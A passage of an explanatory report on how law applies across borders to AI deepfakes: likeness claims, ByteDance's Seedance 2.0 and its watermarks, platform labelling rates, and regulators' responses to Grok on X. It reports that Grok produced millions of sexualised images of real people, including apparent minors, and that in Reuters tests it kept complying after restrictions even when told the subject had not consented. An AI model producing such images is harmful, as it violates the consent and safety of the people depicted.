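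If the singer lived in Rome, the judge would split the case, as in Treppoz's Khaby Lame example. The law of her nationality would decide whether she had a personality right, and the law of the place where the wrong occurred would decide the consequences of an infringement. American courts sometimes split cases too. In a dispute over Russian news articles, a judge in New York used Russian law to decide who owned them and American law to decide whether a newspaper had infringed the owners' rights.

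EU law limits what the French singer can demand from the platform. The Court held in *eDate* that a member state may not, in principle, impose stricter requirements on an online service from another member state than the service's home country does. A French judge might therefore have to check that Irish law would also hold the platform liable. The Serbian agency does not have this protection, but making the agency pay would be much harder.

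### Removing the clip worldwide

The French singer's biggest advantage is that her home court can order removal. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether such an order can reach viewers outside Europe. Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, wanted Facebook to delete a comment that called her a traitor and her party fascist. The Court held that the e-commerce directive, the EU law that then governed hosts, did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. An order could also cover identical posts, and equivalent ones that a platform could find with automated tools and without making its own legal assessment. Such an order would help against re-uploads of the energy drink clip, including slightly edited ones.

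Glawischnig-Piesczek's own order covered only Austria, despite critics' fears that one small country's courts could now censor the internet for everyone. Verfassungsblog's *No “Censor for the World”* (2020) explains that Austrian courts give orders wider effect only if the claimant expressly asks, which she had not done. Facebook had already blocked the comment in Austria, and the Austrian Supreme Court tacitly accepted this as compliance. The same court had considered how far an order could reach a few months earlier, when the broadcaster ORF sued Facebook for copyright infringement. According to The IPKat's *Austria's highest civil court applies CJEU Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2020), the court would have allowed a worldwide order, but ORF hadn't requested one either.

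In the ORF case, the Austrian judges also remarked that copyright claims stop at national borders but personality rights generally do not. If other courts agree, Denmark's plan to protect likenesses through copyright law could make it harder for Danish victims to obtain worldwide removal. The remark does not bind Danish courts, which could treat the new right as a personality right despite its place in copyright law.

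Irish courts would probably enforce a French order against the platform's Irish subsidiary, because they generally have to enforce French judgments. If the host had no European subsidiary or assets, the singer would have to ask an American court to recognise the order.

### Taking a foreign judgment to America

Foreign judgments about speech face a special obstacle in the United States. The SPEECH Act, in full the U.S. Congress's *Securing the Protection of Our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless it passes several tests:

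- The foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway.
- The foreign court's jurisdiction met American standards of due process.
- A judgment against an online service is consistent with Section 230.

Whoever wants to enforce the judgment must prove all this, and normally has to pay the other side's legal fees if the attempt fails on one of these grounds. An American defendant can ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for an enforcement action.

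The Act's broad definition of defamation includes claims that speech is false or has "presented any person in a false light", so it might cover a French judgment that the advert made people believe the singer liked the drink. The French singer would do better to base her case only on the use of her voice without permission, because the Act applies only to defamation judgments. Goldman (2010), in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*, pointed out that claimants usually add other claims to a defamation suit. A judge might still decide that a permission claim was really about falsehood.

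*Recognition of foreign judgments in defamation cases* (Letters Blogatory, 2011) explains that state law normally governs recognition outside the Act. Most states have statutes that cover foreign money judgments but not orders to delete a clip, so the singer would have to rely on the court's willingness to cooperate. Judges can also refuse to enforce a judgment that offends public policy. In 2001 a federal judge in California refused on free speech grounds to enforce the French order against Yahoo's Nazi auctions, although an appeals court later dismissed the case without settling that point. A money judgment over an unlabelled energy drink advert would be less controversial than an order to remove political speech, because the First Amendment gives misleading advertising little protection.

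### Victims choose courts too

Congress passed the SPEECH Act because it objected to claimants picking favourable countries. The Act's findings describe people "seeking out foreign jurisdictions" with weaker protection for speech to sue American writers there. Treppoz explains that the EU's old rule limiting each court to local damage was also meant to discourage this practice, in particular by claimants taking their cases to British courts.

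The Nashville singer could sue somebody in at least five places: Tennessee, Germany, Ireland, Serbia and China. Her lawyers would compare them much as a company compares places to put its servers. Choosing a court this way seems fair when the victim has a real link to it or the defendant does business there. It is harder to defend when a wealthy claimant picks a distant court mainly because the defendant can't afford to appear. An ordinary person whose face is used in an advert usually can't afford to sue abroad, so the choice mostly benefits celebrities.

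### A host with no assets in any of the three places

In another version of the original singer's case, a video site with no office, staff or money in China, the European Union or the United States replaces the American platform. Its owners are known but ignore letters from abroad. The private claims in Germany hardly change on paper. In the United States, jurisdiction becomes harder to establish, and Karen Hepp could not establish it even against two American companies.

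Losing the Irish subsidiary is much more serious, because the singer can no longer get a removal order from a court with power over the host. She would also have no assets against which to enforce a German award of damages. She could ask the courts where the host is based for help, but whether they gave it would depend entirely on local law. If the agency paid to promote the advert, the payment company might agree to cut off the host. Otherwise she would have to persuade search engines to drop the page or internet providers to block it, and people with a direct link might still reach it.

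The agency's position would not change, because its duty to disclose the deepfake depends on where it expects people to watch. The host's location therefore matters far more for getting the clip removed than for proving the agency did something wrong.

### The clip enters mainland China

Finally, suppose someone reposts the clip on Douyin while the original stays on the American platform. The mainland rules cover that copy, so Douyin must check and label it like any other upload. However, the overseas edition may never have added the metadata mark that Douyin looks for.

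A label would not satisfy the singer, but she could also ask for the clip to be removed. Peng and Lee write that platforms must promptly remove unlawful material after a notice or an order from regulators. She could sue the person who reposted the clip, and real-name registration should make that person identifiable. Under China's choice-of-law statute, the court would again apply Tennessee law to decide whether she had a right in her voice. It could enforce its own judgment without help from abroad.

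The Chinese app company would have no new duties, because the repost doesn't turn its overseas edition into a service for the mainland public. The Serbian agency would also be unaffected unless it had arranged the repost. So the singer would get her quickest remedy in a country where she may have very few fans, while viewers in Germany could still watch the original.

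## Videos made with Chinese generators and posted abroad

The advert in the hypothetical case came from the overseas edition of a Chinese video app. A real product of this kind caused a dispute in 2026. On 12 February, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind Douyin and TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0 in mainland China. It turns text, pictures, video and audio into short clips with matching sound. ByteDance later sold it abroad, which allows a comparison of how it treats real people's faces in the two markets.

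### The complaints about Seedance 2.0

The day before the official release, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a video on X of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and this clip caused most of the trouble. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Robinson said the video took a two-line prompt.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the Hollywood studios, condemned Seedance 2.0 within two days, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Disney followed a day later. The Decoder reported that Disney's lawyer called the model a "virtual smash-and-grab" of the company's characters. On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) described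 it as the MPA's first to a major AI firm. In March, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, and Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance urging it to shut the model down, according to *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), an announcement from Welch's office.

The complaints involved both the studios' copyright in their films and characters and the right of Cruise and Pitt to control the use of their own faces. The letters from Disney and the MPA were mainly about copyright, which has the wide treaty protection that likeness lacks. Treaties therefore protected a character like Darth Vader better than they protected Tom Cruise's face.

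The Decoder warned that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company might be nearly impossible. An automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026), lists no reports of legal action as of 26 March. The MPA did not have to test whether enforcement was possible, because ByteDance signed an agreement with it on copyright safeguards on 17 August, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). ByteDance had good reason to negotiate because it has large businesses abroad and wanted to sell Seedance there. A small developer with no business overseas could have ignored the letter.

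The agreement does little for actors. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted that the two sides had not shared specific details. Their public statements, reprinted in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), mention intellectual property but not likeness. Filters that block film characters will probably also block the likenesses of some actors who play them, but only as a side effect.

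### Real faces in the mainland and overseas editions

Mainland customers can use Seedance through the editing app Jianying, and foreign customers through its counterpart, CapCut. ByteDance restricted the mainland version first, before Hollywood complained. The model could reportedly imitate a person's voice closely from only a photo of their face, and TechNode (2026) reported on 10 February that the company had suspended the feature. *实测 Seedance 2.0*, a review by the Chinese reseller 302.AI, adds that public objections from leading creators, including Tim of the video channel 影视飓风, helped delay ByteDance's sale of access to developers.

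CapCut adopted a stricter rule than the consent prompt that mainland law requires. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) said the company was restricting users' ability to make videos from images or videos containing real faces during the initial rollout. The Next Web (2026) considered this a direct response to the deepfake controversy. Users cannot get past the restriction by ticking a box, but it is cruder than a consent rule because it also affects people who want to animate their own portraits.

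However, it covers only what users upload, and Robinson said he had typed a prompt. To stop a clip like his, the company has to filter names in prompts or recognise faces in the output. Its filters seem to have improved by August, when PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* described a test in which the next version of the model blocked deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt. For most people, the restriction on uploaded faces matters more, because a filter can be built to recognise film stars but not every private individual. CapCut's announcement of the new version, *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026), does not mention that restriction. It cites a general ban on unauthorised use of likeness, which CapCut enforces through blocked prompts, moderation and user reports.

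The rules also depend on where a customer buys access. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the block on real faces as a feature of CapCut and lists other sellers, including Higgsfield, which charged $0.30 per second of video. ComfyUI, a tool for building AI image and video workflows, lets users animate a real person's portrait after verification. If that check confirms the person shown has agreed, it is closer to a true consent rule than anything in CapCut or Chinese law.

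Disputes over likeness also arise within China. Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, reported that the actress had sued two ByteDance companies and an individual over the alleged use of her likeness. Social media users had posted clips of AI-generated dramas on Hongguo, a ByteDance app, with characters who looked and sounded like her. A Beijing court scheduled a hearing for 10 November. Li does not say which generator produced the dramas. If Zhao wins, she can collect from companies in Beijing, a considerable advantage over an American actor, who would have to seek a Chinese judgment or enforce an American one in China.

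OpenAI had faced similar complaints a few months earlier over its video generator, Sora 2. When the Sora app launched in autumn 2025, it was supposed to depict living people only if they had opted in, but clips of the actor Bryan Cranston got through anyway. Users could depict dead celebrities freely. In October OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. It also paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. TheWrap observed that most studios had pressed OpenAI quietly but were far more direct with ByteDance, which was an easier target. Both companies added filters, so their nationality seems to have affected the tone of the complaints more than the result. According to the 302.AI review, Sora 2 had left the market by April 2026.

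### Release dates and the law abroad

CapCut first offered Seedance 2.0 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. It added European countries on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. The July announcement of Seedance 2.5 listed Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America but not the United States, even though CapCut released a new image model there at the same time.

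This launch order is weak evidence of jurisdictional arbitrage. It would suit a company that wanted to avoid American courts, but companies often launch in stages, and CapCut gave no legal reason for the order. Some foreign users were entering China's stricter legal system to get a better model sooner. According to the 302.AI review, foreign developers scrambled for Chinese phone numbers to register for the mainland edition.

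CapCut's overseas edition is outside China's labelling rules because it does not serve the mainland public. The law firm Linklaters summarises the provider's duty as labelling AI content "disseminated in China". Jianying, the mainland edition, must follow the rules, but someone in Chengdu could use the exception that allows copies without a visible label and send the file to a friend in Canada, who posts it on X. ByteDance would have complied, X would have no duty under Chinese law, and the file might contain only the metadata mark.

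Foreign laws cover parts of the problem. CapCut sells Seedance in Europe, so the AI Act's marking duty applies to it, and the disclosure duty applies to its professional users there. Seedance 2.0 reached Europe early enough to get extra time to comply, until 2 December. Seedance 2.5 was due to start rolling out in the week after 31 July and may have missed the cut-off by days.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks their services create. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as a measure platforms could take but does not make them compulsory.

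In the United States, Cruise and Pitt would have to rely mainly on state publicity law. A claim against Robinson under California's statute would probably fail because he apparently had nothing to sell. ByteDance charges for Seedance, so a claim against it is more plausible, as the voice actors' case against Lovo suggests. Nobody has yet tested this argument in court against a general video generator.

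### What happens to the marks on a file

CapCut says that its Seedance clips have a visible watermark, an invisible one and Content Credentials. Content Credentials follow C2PA, a standard named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software attaches a manifest, a cryptographically signed record of how it made or edited the file. The manifest also contains a digital fingerprint of the content, so a checking tool can detect later changes to it. The tool cannot detect that someone deleted the whole manifest, because the result looks like any other file without one.

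Protection against tampering is optional for the Chinese metadata label, so anyone with basic software can often erase the label or add it to a genuine video.

An invisible watermark usually survives better than metadata because there is no separate record to delete, though routine edits can still damage it. Other platforms may also be unable to read it. CapCut says its watermark "will help us identify content", which does not mean that X or YouTube can read it. Google's watermark, SynthID, is easier for outsiders to check because the company's Gemini assistant can look for it.

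| Mark | Who can read it | After re-encoding | After cropping | After upload to a large platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Any viewer | Survives | Lost if it was in the part removed | Survives |
| Chinese metadata field | Anyone with a metadata viewer | Lost unless the software copies it | Depends on the software | Usually lost |
| C2PA manifest | Anyone with a free checking tool | Lost or invalid unless the software supports C2PA | Invalid unless the software adds a new entry | Usually lost |
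| ByteDance's invisible watermark | ByteDance | Designed to survive | Designed to survive | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Google's SynthID | Anyone, through Gemini | Designed to survive | Designed to survive | Survived in a September 2026 test |

A platform can read a clip's metadata when it arrives, add a label, and then discard the metadata when it compresses the video for streaming. If someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has much less information for deciding whether to label it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) makes the same point about platforms that re-encode uploads.

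On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether AI marks survive posting on social media. They generated 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded them again where possible. Most of the original marks were gone, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own label to the downloaded files, both in the metadata and as Content Credentials. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks recommend that labels stay with content when people share it again, which the other three platforms do not consistently ensure.

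### How often platforms label AI content

The same experiment provides the newest measure of how well platforms detect AI content. The researchers used an empty account and checked each post after 24 hours. Platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 percent). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube, which received only videos, 5 of 8. Nearly all the files had standard marks when the researchers uploaded them, so they were easy to detect.

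Platforms did worse in earlier tests. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. In its March 2026 audit of more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Its rise to 14 of 17 by September is encouraging, but the two tests used different tools and the later one was very small.

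Three of the September files came from Kling and HappyHorse, generators owned by the Chinese companies Kuaishou and Alibaba. They had no C2PA manifest, and their only machine-readable mark was a metadata entry reading "AIGC – Label 1", which matches the Chinese standard's field name and its value for AI-generated content. The companies had apparently left the Chinese mark in files they supplied to researchers in Europe.

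Platforms labelled only 4 of the 11 uploads of these files. X labelled none. Instagram and YouTube labelled the HappyHorse video but nothing from Kling, even though the Kling files had the same metadata entry. Both platforms also labelled a file from Luma, an American generator, that had no machine-readable mark, so they were probably using some other signal, such as YouTube's internal detection system. TikTok is the most likely to be reading the Chinese mark, since it labelled both videos that had it and neither of the unmarked Luma files. But it did not label the Kling image, and there are too few files to be sure.

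Platforms labelled the two CapCut files more often, in 5 of 7 uploads, though X again labelled neither. The video came from Seedance 1.0, an older model than the one that upset Hollywood. A Chinese company that wants foreign platforms to recognise its output would therefore benefit from adding Content Credentials, as CapCut does, and the AI Act may push it to do so.

Test uploads make the system look better than it is, because the researchers left the marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined a random sample of 500 by hand. Among posts found through keywords such as "war", "police" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.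 The sample is also too small to rank the platforms. Still, a third is a better estimate than 61 percent of how often deepfakes on sensitive topics are labelled.

### Making the marks compatible

Two systems for marking AI-generated content have developed in parallel, even within ByteDance. Feng reported in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content* (2024) that TikTok had begun to label content by reading metadata from other services, while Douyin had published a separate standard that the Chinese industry had not yet widely adopted. China's mandatory standard has since settled which system applies domestically. TikTok has moved closer to C2PA, joining its steering committee in July 2026, according to the marketing firm Makeinfluence. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, another marketing source, C2PA added a dedicated AI disclosure field in April.

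A platform that reads one of the two marks should be able to add a check for the other without difficulty, since both can be stored in XMP, a common metadata format. Digital Policy Alert describes a Chinese guide that specifies XMP for labels in image files, with its own prefix to distinguish the fields. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, also uses XMP for its AI field.

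But platforms do not always read even the marks common in the West. IPTC found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they were not checking the IPTC field. The identification number that the Chinese label gives each item is harder to reconcile because, as IPTC pointed out, there is no globally recognised system for numbering individual pieces of content. A foreign platform could copy the number, but it would need the Chinese provider's help to learn anything from it.

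The law may require some of this work. The AI Act already calls for interoperable marks. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853, as passed in 2025, requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA meets that description, but lawyers could argue over whether the Chinese field does, since apps with hundreds of millions of users include it but few foreign platforms support it.

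*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes hiding information that identifies the user in the generated content itself. Investigators could trace a harmful clip even after a platform had stripped its metadata, which would help victims of anonymous attackers. But the proposal conflicts with the European Commission's view that marking should not involve processing information about who created the content, so a generator sold worldwide could not easily use the same mark everywhere.

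### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. So a foreign customer who makes a clip in CapCut would not trigger the controls. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim but said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

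These controls apply to technology, so they would not give an actor any claim over a clip, but they could influence where companies run their models. If the final list included video models, a company might need a licence to install one on servers in Singapore, but not to keep it in China and sell access over the internet. A company that served foreigners from Chinese servers would then find it harder to argue that its service was not provided "within the territory" under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Some export editions could come back under China's consent and labelling rules, although the draft was not written for that purpose.

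## Grok on X: one product under many regulators

ByteDance made Seedance, but the clips people made with it mostly caused trouble on other companies' platforms. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was built into Musk's own social network, X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the result would appear publicly under the post. Musk's companies were therefore both the provider of the AI tool and the host of the images.

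X launched a feature for editing images in late December 2025, and users soon found that Grok would undress the people in the pictures. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes large numbers of photo-realistic fakes of women and children. On 2 January Paris prosecutors confirmed that they would investigate, according to Hendrix (2026), *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*. Grok was still making the images on 7 January, as Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*.

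### How many images Grok made

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. From this sample, it estimated that about three million of the images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and conservatively estimated 1.8 million over nine days.

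The estimate for children is much less certain than the total, because it implies only about a hundred such images in the sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a minimum, "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but some of the images may not meet the legal definition. Not every sexualised picture is non-consensual, since some users will have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people. Even so, a small fraction of three million would be a very large number of victims.

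### Who acted

| Authority | Law | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Investigation open since 12 January, narrowed in October; no fine |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation open since 26 January; no decision |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Inquiry open since February; no decision announced |
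| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Raid in February; investigating judges in charge since May; no trial |
| Indonesia | Government powers to block online services | Grok suspended in January, then restored |
| Malaysia | Government powers to block online services | Grok suspended in January, then restored |
| California | State law | Inquiry opened in January; no result announced |

Other governments acted too. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists India, Japan and the Philippines among those that investigated, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. California's inquiry began soon after Ofcom's, according to the law firm CMS in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

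### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services with a significant number of British users, wherever the company has its headquarters. Its duties concern a platform's systems more than any single post. A platform where users share content must assess the risk that people will come across illegal material, take proportionate steps to prevent this, minimize how long such material stays up, and remove it swiftly once it knows about it. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent are "priority" content, which platforms must work to keep users from seeing at all. Platforms must also give users an easy way to report illegal material and use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography.

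Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) names the provider of X and sets out the penalties it could face. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the platform, or internet providers to block it.

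Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It then sent legally binding requests for information. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom's researchers planned to test the service in February and March with their own accounts and devices. They found that some accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X, and X fixed this. In October Ofcom therefore set aside the child protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. If the evidence supports it, Ofcom's next formal step is a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision.

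The Act has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a picture a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless other users can see it or it is pornographic. For pornography, the provider's only duty is to keep children away from it. Ofcom could therefore investigate the images that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, although the same company's technology made both. This gap exists because the drafters wrote the Act mostly for platforms and search engines, not because of a border. The UK's data protection regulator can cover more of these cases, and is investigating both X and xAI.

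### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It places extra duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their service every year, and before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and Article 42 requires reports to the European Commission. According to Eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, systemic risk concerns a platform's design and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content.

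The Commission can therefore ask whether X examined a foreseeable danger and did enough about it, and should not need to prove that X knew about any particular image. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions. The Irish media regulator is taking part because X has its European base in Ireland. A woman whose photograph Grok altered gets no damages from this procedure, although she may benefit if X changes its system.

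Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The reports classed child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and mostly treated the protection of minors as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

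X could reply that the editing feature launched only in late December 2025, probably after X had finished its latest report. But Grok was already part of X by then, and the duty to report before a risky launch exists for this situation. The Commission has also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over a weak assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes the Commission's finding that Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service. It would be odd to treat a company more leniently for leaving a risk out altogether.

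A fine can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but the procedure is slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and did not announce preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in the autumn of 2028, though the Commission has called the Grok case a priority and may well move faster. X does sometimes cooperate. In July the Commission approved its plan to correct other breaches of the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). US officials have been pressing the EU to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and Vergnolle argues that failure in a case involving children would weaken the DSA everywhere.

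### Data protection and French criminal law

Ireland's data protection regulator leads for the whole EU because of X's Irish base. It is investigating whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's photographs, built in safeguards, and carried out the required impact assessment. Data protection law fits the victims' complaint more closely than the DSA because it gives rights to the person in the picture. It also depends less on whether an image counts as intimate, since an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person is personal data.

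The French case began in January 2025 with complaints about X's algorithm, and prosecutors later added Grok. They raided X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive, for interviews on 20 April, but Musk did not appear. The case then went to investigating judges, and the prosecutors' statement of 7 May lists nine suspected offences (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Two directly cover the images: complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and distributing AI-made sexual content that shows a person without consent. Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step short of trial. If they fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation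 into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

Criminal law lets the state pursue managers personally, which neither Ofcom nor the Commission is doing here, but it requires proof of more than a poor risk assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors suspect someone may have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. X denies any wrongdoing. The US Justice Department has declined to assist the investigation. According to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, Brousse, a deputy prosecutor, was still calling in August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a book.

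### What X changed

X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). It then limited public image generation to paying subscribers, which Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI and digital affairs, called a "scam" (Indonesia Tribune, *It's a Scam*, 2026). Payment details make abusers easier to identify, but X was also charging for the feature while under investigation over it.

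On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. X would also stop users from generating such images if they appeared to be in countries where the images were illegal. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" the next day and kept its investigation open.

### How geoblocking works and how it fails

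Every device that connects to a website sends an internet address, and commercial databases match ranges of addresses to countries. A company can add other clues, such as a phone's location, its SIM card or the customer's billing address. When a request seems to come from a blocked country, the server refuses it. The same check can control who sees a finished image.

A user can get around the address check with a virtual private network, as people in China do to get around the filters there. The company must also apply the check everywhere it offers the model. Grok was available on X, on its own website and in an app, so a user blocked on one could switch to another.

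A more basic weakness is that a block on the feature depends on where the maker is, while the harm depends mostly on who the victim is and who sees the image. If a man in Texas makes a fake of a woman in Leeds, a British block does not affect him. X could also hide the picture from viewers in Britain, but a colleague of hers travelling in Spain could still see it, save it and send it to Leeds.

A company also has to decide what "illegal" means in each country. In January, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February. Read literally, X's promise did not oblige it to block private creation in Britain during the three weeks before that. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini pictures fall outside it.

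### Compliance or arbitrage

There is a good case that geoblocking is simply compliance, because national laws apply to national territory and a company that follows British rules in Britain has done what Parliament asked. Ofcom accepts this, and in its January statement, reproduced in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, it pointed out that platforms can protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content. In May it accepted a commitment from X to withhold terrorist groups' accounts in the UK, with no promise to remove them worldwide. Geoblocking also addresses Johnson and Post's old worry that an online publisher would have to obey every country's law at once, which could let the strictest government set the rules for everyone.

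The less charitable reading is that X knew by mid-January what people were doing with Grok and could stop it, yet tied part of the restriction to local law. It could then keep the feature, and the subscriptions, wherever the rules were weaker. X did not move a company or a server to a data haven, but sorting users by country has much the same benefit and costs far less.

X's wording cannot settle the question, because a company that only wanted to comply would also use legality as its test. The kind of content matters more. If a country bans insults to its king, people elsewhere still have good reason to read them, so a local block is a sensible compromise. It is much harder to think of anyone abroad with a legitimate interest in images that undress a woman without her consent. Some pictures of real people in swimwear are harmless, such as a model's own advert, but a consent check would handle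 those better than blocking by country. The arbitrage reading is therefore stronger for sexual images of identifiable people.

### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended Grok by 11 January, the day before Ofcom opened its investigation and two weeks before the Commission did. A government can block a service without showing what the company's risk assessment contained or giving the company months to reply. X announced its restrictions three days after the suspensions. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but X was also under pressure from Ofcom, the French prosecutors and a great deal of bad publicity, so nobody can say how much the blocks contributed.

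The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia cut off every Grok user in each country, including people with no interest in fake nudes, but did nothing to stop users abroad from targeting Indonesian or Malaysian women. Both governments had restored access by early February, after X offered safeguards, and so gave up their strongest means of pressure before anyone could know whether the safeguards would last. Ofcom says British law sets a high bar for blocking and that it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

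Formal investigations are slow, but they let regulators force X to hand over documents, and their findings can support a lasting order. After eleven months, none of the European investigations has produced a fine over Grok. The worst of the harm happened in about two weeks, so a procedure that takes years cannot help those victims in time, although a large fine might persuade the next company to test its product before launch.

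### What testers found later

The January restrictions only partly worked. Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts around the time of the announcement, and in 29 of 43 later that month, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeated this finding in October. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the images on the earlier scale, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations. The test was small and the reporters were trying to get a bad result, but a working safeguard would have failed far less often.

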